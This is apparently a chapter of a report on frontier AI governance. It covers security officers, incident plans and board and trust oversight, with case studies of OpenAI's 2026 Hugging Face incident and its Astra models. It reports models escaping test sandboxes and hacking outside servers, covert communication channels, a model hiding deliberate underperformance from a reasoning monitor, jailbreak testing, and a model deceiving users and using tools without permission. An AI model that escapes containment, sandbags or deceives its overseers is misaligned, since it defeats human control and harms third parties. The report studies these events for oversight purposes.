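### The security chief's part in the review

A company's chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting its systems and data. At OpenAI, the CISO is one of several officers who may propose changes to the governance framework. But the signatories also need the CISO's judgement on each important model.

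The CISO could help most by writing a short statement for the file. In it, the CISO would name the strongest attacker the company could probably stop, list any missing or suspended controls, and state whether the company can enforce the proposed restrictions. A CISO has no special ability to judge a virology test and doesn't need a general veto. But if the CISO reports that the company cannot enforce a restriction, leaders should not approve a release that depends on it.

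The CISO also needs some independence from research. Soon after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced strict controls that it acknowledged would slow its researchers. A CISO who reported to the head of research would have to persuade their own manager to accept such a slowdown. Since the CISO is responsible for many of the controls, somebody outside the security department should test them.

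Large technology companies already have security departments and governance covering thousands of products, and they connect their AI frameworks to these in different ways. Amazon's February 2025 framework, which involves the chief security officer when a model crosses a threshold, is part of a company-wide responsible AI programme.

Microsoft's framework of the same month applies stronger security to models with higher risk ratings and is subject to the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. After a US government review criticised its security in 2024, Microsoft appointed deputy CISOs across its main engineering divisions, including one for AI. It also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. This gives them a financial reason to accept a delay to improve security, but only if their pay goals cover the security of model weights.

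Google DeepMind's framework, also from February 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each capability threshold: SL2 for its biological and cyber thresholds, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Google's company-wide Trust and Compliance Council is one of the bodies that may review a plan. The main advantage of this approach is that a signatory can easily check whether a model has the recommended protection. However, SL2 seems low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since it is meant to stop a lone professional hacker.

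### Sending an incident back to the signatories

An incident plan sets out who does what when a safeguard fails. OpenAI has one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity. Under the safety plan, staff decide whether a report from a monitor, an employee or a customer describes a real incident. They then judge how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the problem and look for its cause, while others decide whether the company has to report it. The EU's Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights.

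A company can repair a fault through these steps without asking whether the model should still be in use. OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses this. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI conducts a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model if a serious incident materially undermines the recorded reasons for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't require the original signatories to approve the model again.

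A stricter plan would suspend the approval automatically after certain incidents, such as the theft of weights or an escape from a test system. The person on duty could stop the model, but only the original signatories could restart it. They would receive the original text of the first alert, the assumption that had failed, and the evidence for the repair. The response team could handle minor incidents as long as leaders regularly received a count of them, since a series of small failures may mean the original risk estimate was wrong.

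TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* reports similar advice from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance tells companies to confirm that their teams can shut down risky activity, to assign someone to respond when an AI system behaves unexpectedly, and to rehearse. At a company that develops AI models, the rehearsal should include the executives who approve releases, and should preferably take place outside working hours.

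### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had escaped from the test system and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. No person directed the attack, but a company needs many of the same controls to contain a model as to stop a dishonest employee. The bodies that review misuse risk at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), also reviewed the response to this attack.

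OpenAI had relied on isolation to contain the models. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, as testers do when they measure ability. It was also not running its main monitoring system on these tests, although monitoring, unlike filters, would not have affected the scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. OpenAI's chief scientist attributed the lack of monitoring on the tests to underestimating the model.

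OpenAI's rules at the time made such a mistake easier. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for a model that reached the highest threshold, Critical. But staff have to test a model to find out whether it has reached Critical, and those tests are dangerous if it has. A test system therefore needs protection suited to the most capable model that staff might plausibly be testing.

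According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), people at the company also noticed signs of trouble before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others through an unauthorised channel, and models reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of a shared internal service. They replaced the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Models were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first sighting.

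The leaders handling the problem in early July did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. One team had seen it in May, but the people who could act on it had not received the warning in a usable form. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the on-call staff made a poor decision in June or a sensible one with poor information.

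Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models did much of the work of the attack within 13 hours. A committee cannot meet, read a file and decide in that time, so before a test begins, leaders have to give someone the authority to stop it.

Security experts disagree about how much the incident shows about isolation itself. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that it did not challenge the usual assumptions about sandboxes, because this one had a hole and apparently nobody was monitoring the system. He may be right about the principle, but a highly capable model can look for holes that its testers don't know about, so leaders should ask for evidence that the test system is isolated.

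### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred researchers from using it. It also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, because it had also concluded that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities.

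The most expensive change was to monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check a model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

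Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, a company that spent $500 million a year running monitored models would spend about another $100 million on monitoring them. Managers will be tempted to save some of that money, so any cut in monitoring coverage should require the same approval as removing a filter.

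After a severe alert, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the staff on call let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI is right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but frequent false alarms would create pressure to relax the rule. Leaders should therefore see how many alerts were false and how often the teams paused a run. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

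The safety reviews OpenAI described in November take place when a model moves from isolated research to employee use, and again before release. They probably would not have stopped the research model from escaping, because it escaped during the research stage and OpenAI describes no review before that stage begins. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and once employees start using a model, it monitors all use that involves tools.

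OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July activity. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of escape might be harder to detect.

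A real escape tested the monitoring system on 20 September, when a model in training used a fault in the network settings to get limited internet access. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. Isolation had failed again despite two months of work on it, but this time the company noticed within minutes. One success doesn't establish how often the system would miss an escape, but it is much stronger evidence than the replay.

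### Whether the law covers a test

The incident also raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company is only testing. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem, in which its Claude models accessed the systems of three organisations without permission during hacking tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes this to a configuration error at Irregular, a testing partner, that gave the models access to the real internet instead of the intended simulation. A company's leaders therefore need evidence about their contractors' test systems as well as their own.

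Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission later sent them formal requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

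The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In August, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules might not cover the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The exemption also has a practical justification, since companies might run fewer of the tests that reveal danger if every dangerous laboratory result created legal liability.

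A Commission official gave the opposing view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Act gives this view some support, because its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. But the companies had not intended to test in the real world, and a court might not accept that an accident brings an exempt model under the Act.

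OpenAI distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release" model, so Sol was presumably already on the market. That would make it harder for OpenAI to defend itself by describing all of the activity as research on an unreleased product. However, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in, which may help OpenAI. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

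A company that wants to be safe under either interpretation should approve dangerous tests the way it approves releases. Before the first run, a named person would accept the risk in writing, after seeing evidence that the isolation works, the monitors are on, and someone awake has the authority to stop the test.

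## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it might be too good at hacking. On 3 September it released the model, with restrictions, as GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published a great deal about the first decision and very little about the second.

### From suspicion to a rating

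A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day, telling a news outlet first, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

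Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary, but OpenAI immediately paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it was still holding back a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs and was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

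The August pauses overlapped. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident had already covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. It described these larger runs as training for future versions of Astra, so the hold probably did not delay the version released in September. OpenAI did not name the person or group that approved the restart.

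On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first time it had given any model that rating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* described the threshold as theoretical until then.

### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from standard tests and from longer attacks on real software. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because Astra's training data might have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled.

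OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two unknown flaws. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI used an updated version of that test, which keeps the model offline.

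| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

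The most relevant evidence came from experiments in which Astra attacked real, well-defended software while OpenAI's security experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain greater privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

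Irregular, an outside security company, got a weaker result. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the successes OpenAI described in detail were against one browser and one operating system. An executive who wanted a lower rating could have argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI instead chose the rating that required more safeguards, which is to its credit, although a Critical rating also advertises a model's abilities to people who defend computer systems.

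The biology rating is harder to assess. Astra exceeded OpenAI's reference scores on three of four tests for the High threshold, so OpenAI treated it as High. Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical. Three of those were new, and their pass marks were preliminary, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI does not say whether it set the pass marks before testing Astra.

OpenAI also found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When staff told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught, a monitor reading its written reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time. The same monitor detected it almost every time with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. This limitation hardly affects the cyber rating, which is already the highest, but it weakens the finding that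 Astra is below Critical in biology.

### The safeguards and the restricted abilities

OpenAI required protection against people using Astra for serious cyberattacks and against Astra attacking systems without permission. Internally, it encrypted the model's weights and monitored all use with tools. Employees could use Astra only after it passed an alignment test, and OpenAI restricted their use at first.

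For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts in one test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. However, real attempts are not independent, and the tests measured only the model's own refusals, without the filters in the released product.

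Those filters check conversations in two stages, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Four private companies tried to jailbreak the protected model, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and staff added protections against them. One part of those searches used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for the outside companies' effort, so readers can't tell how much the companies' results show about the model's protections.

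OpenAI reserved the most useful offensive abilities for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw with ordinary access, and 92% with the programme's Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Individual members must use stronger account security because anyone who took over an account would get far more help than an ordinary customer.

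Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI had said that such work would at first be open only to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered the model to selected Daybreak organisations on 3 September, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

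### What the outside evaluators could establish

In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. The system card's outside results on hacking ability come from Irregular. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model's knowledge and its safeguards. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also answered slightly fewer harmless ones.

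The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research mainly examined the model's own conduct. Unauthorised attacks by the model were one of the two dangers OpenAI had to guard against. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked planted targets outside its assigned task. AISI used a different simulation and recorded out-of-scope malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently outside one. Still, leaders who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a picture.

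Both evaluators had little time. Apollo tested Astra for three days and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. AISI could not finish testing whether monitors would catch Astra when it worked independently with tools. The release came just 27 days after OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the evaluators' reservations, but it went ahead with the release before they could resolve them.

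### Who approved the release

The system card covers the approval in one sentence, stating that the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch". This matches OpenAI's framework, which requires the group to make a recommendation and leadership to decide. The wording suggests that the group and leadership agreed.

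OpenAI does not publish the recommendation, its date or any dissent. It also does not name the decision-maker, who could have been chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designated. It is unclear how complete the evidence was at the time of the decision. On 1 September, while still running a new round of jailbreak tests, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. That may have been a provisional view, with formal approval following the last results, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing the approval date.

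The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee is unclear. OpenAI promised in its *Update on safety and security practices* that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and its first Critical model was plainly a major release. But neither the *Path to Astra* post nor the card's account of its ratings and safeguards mentions the committee. OpenAI may well have held a briefing without publishing anything about it.

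### The pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training escaped its restrictions by using the system that looks up website addresses to pass questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring caught the escape within minutes. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run failed to stop automatically as it should have, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

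Unless this alert fell below the highest priority, staff missed OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline for pausing a suspicious run by about two hours.

In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. On 25 September, five days after the escape, OpenAI announced a pause in all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also abandoned training of the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. That seems realistic, but OpenAI did not say who would decide when training could resume.

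### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than its predecessor. But ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones in internal tests and used outside tools without asking permission.

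None of these reasons concerns misuse. A model that misleads its users or exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. But a model that competently helps a criminal does what its user wants, and other people suffer the harm. A company might therefore hold back an unreliable model and still release a reliable one that would be dangerous if misused.

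The decision also required less sacrifice than abandoning a whole generation of models, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and OpenAI planned to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced political pressure over their models. The case still shows that OpenAI would cancel a launch close to its planned date for stated safety reasons.

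The decision may have followed from the Critical rules, since OpenAI requires safeguards against unauthorised cyberattacks by a model at that level. But in published remarks, Jain referred only to a general bar for safety and alignment. OpenAI treated the decision as separate from the September training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

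The events of August are better evidence about misuse. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly to strengthen protections against the model's use in cyberattacks. However, it did eventually release the model, and outsiders can't measure the delay because OpenAI had not published a launch date.

### What outsiders can check

| Step | Status | What is public or missing |
|---|---|---|
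| Capability tests | Documented | Methods, many scores and the main limitations, without details that would help attackers |
| Critical rating | Partly documented | The definition and result, but not who made the finding or how they interpreted "many" |
| Security during development | Partly documented | The main controls, but not a full list of paused work |
| Outside evaluation | Documented | Results and reservations, though some evaluators had only days |
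| Safeguards Report | Partly documented | A public summary of a longer internal report |
| SAG recommendation | Partly documented | That it existed, but not its text, date or any dissent |
| Leadership decision on GPT-6 Astra | Partly documented | The conclusion, but not the decision-maker or date |
| SSC oversight of the release | Not visible | No published account of a briefing or review |
| Terms of release | Documented | Who received access first and which abilities OpenAI restricted |
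| Restart on 28 August | Partly documented | The date and general conditions, but not who approved it |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly documented | The reasons, but not the test scores or the part played by the SAG or SSC |

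## Oversight by the board and independent trustees

OpenAI's directors could have stopped the Astra launch in September 2026 even after the company's leadership had approved it. Outsiders don't know whether the directors considered doing so. A board can hire and dismiss the chief executive, demand reports, question staff and reverse management's decisions. A majority of directors can therefore forbid a release, whereas a safety officer who thinks it is reckless can only object or resign.

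Delaware law also lets directors inspect a company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as directors, and the companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both Delaware corporations. An executive therefore can't simply refuse to show a director an awkward test result. But most directors have other jobs, and they have to know that a result exists before they can ask to see it.

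### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and made chief executive Sam Altman a member, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

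The new committee oversees safety evaluations for major releases and can delay a launch until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's concerns, whereas the first could only make recommendations. In November 2025 Kolter, who still led the four-member committee, declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since attackers could learn from a published objection where a safeguard is weak. But OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee has delayed, since that number wouldn't help attackers.

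The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but owns only a minority stake. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities. They obtained several undertakings:

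- The SSC stays with the nonprofit and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement.
- The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a duty to give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.
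- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. The agreement signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) expressly forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests.

The last undertaking is the most unusual because it bars directors from considering what a delay would cost, which they normally have to do. A director who wanted to launch could still argue that revenue pays for research and so serves the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, though the rule makes that argument harder to use.

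The separation between the boards is modest. Two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board, but the rest may serve on both. A director who does would sometimes have to overrule a decision they had just supported.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that under the deal the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role", and it can control safety procedures as well as halt releases. But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original restructuring, notes that OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have limited the nonprofit to philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general therefore won a substantial concession on paper.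 They can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, which nobody can do for most of the promises in a voluntary safety framework.

Astra would have been a good occasion for the SSC to use its powers. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's executives write that standard and decide whether the safeguards meet it. The SSC could have told them that the standard was too low, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC did.

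### Anthropic's trust and its board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), rather than ordinary shareholders, can choose most of Anthropic's directors because it holds Class T shares, a special class that Anthropic created for this purpose in 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation. Investors ordinarily elect the directors of such a corporation, but the trust gives much of that choice to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

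The trust has five trustees. According to CNA, they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Anthropic has also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, and identified Neil Buddy Shah as the trust's chair at the time. The trustees would probably need help to judge a virology experiment or a software exploit.

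The trust's directors became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). Narasimhan has taken more than 35 medicines through development and approval, so he knows an industry in which a company can't sell a product until a regulator agrees that it is safe.

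NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him, and this would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees some quicker powers. Besides voting on Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, they can demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Such a review gives them information that management did not write.

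Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have usually already approved, so their criticism is more likely to improve the next decision than the current one. Finishing these reviews before the board and the trustees see the report would strengthen oversight more than adding another eminent trustee. Anthropic intends to work towards this and may later require it.

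Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 also disclosed a safety and risk committee of the board. A small committee can meet more often than the full board and learn the subject in more depth. But the safety policy Anthropic published in July assigns its powers to the full board, so employees and investors still need to know which of those powers the committee may use, and whether it sees a risk assessment before a launch.

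### The founders' votes

The trust shares power over Anthropic with the founders. Its seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders can direct all of its votes. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2024, are two of the seven. They approve releases and also have a vote in how the share is used to elect some of the directors who oversee them.

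The founders' block protects the company from new shareholders who might want faster releases, and the trust's majority on the board limits the founders in turn. The block can also end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that this happens if the LLC has no more than two founders left for 90 days in a row. The special share then disappears after a transition of 450 days.

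The rules for changing the trust itself matter more. In the original design, which Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A 50.1% block would give the founders most of the votes they need for that supermajority. Anyone relying on the trust should check whether the charter still lets shareholders do this.

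| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board | The trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest | The existing trustees |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Yes, under ordinary company law | Only by refusing a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Can it replace the chief executive? | No, but the nonprofit can replace the company's directors, who can | Yes | Only by changing the directors |
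| When does it hear of a release decision? | OpenAI has promised briefings on major releases, without a published deadline | Usually after executives approve the Risk Report | Usually after executives approve the Risk Report |

### Boards elsewhere

The other large developers belong to bigger companies, whose directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing or rockets. These developers' 2025 safety frameworks don't require directors to see a model's risk assessment before its release.

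Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the shareholder votes at its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. That committee could reasonably take on catastrophic misuse, though Alphabet did not create it for that purpose. The councils that review Google DeepMind's models consist of senior managers rather than independent directors.

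Meta has a board committee for audit and risk, but Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so a director who blocked one of his releases would depend on him for re-election. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent share sale concentrated power with Elon Musk. An independent committee at either company can ask questions and record its objections in the minutes, but it probably could not win a prolonged dispute with Zuckerberg or Musk.

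Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are better placed to resist the chief executive. A board committee that also covers environmental and social policy oversees the company's responsible AI programme. Microsoft has published little about what that committee sees before a launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to adopt the same basic structure of oversight by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine notes that three of the six companies had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

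Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". CNA reported that the companies agreed on dates for these layers at a 3 December meeting with administration officials.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for monitoring alignment by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
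| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams that run the controls and the auditors, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

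The structure resembles the three lines model. The structure's main advance is that directors are to hear the findings directly from the auditors, without an executive summarising them first.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review, it also has no penalties, supervising agency, definition of an independent auditor or duty to publish the results. It sets no rule for what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense.

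Experts who spoke to AP disagreed about the approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of their mistakes. Pascal is probably right that the accord does little to change the companies' incentives, but it could still have the smaller benefit of making directors better informed.

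The promise about the board committee is the weakest of the December promises. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but only to "aim" to hold the committee's meeting. That meeting is to review compliance with the accord, so a company could meet every deadline without any director having examined a model before its release.

### The duty to oversee

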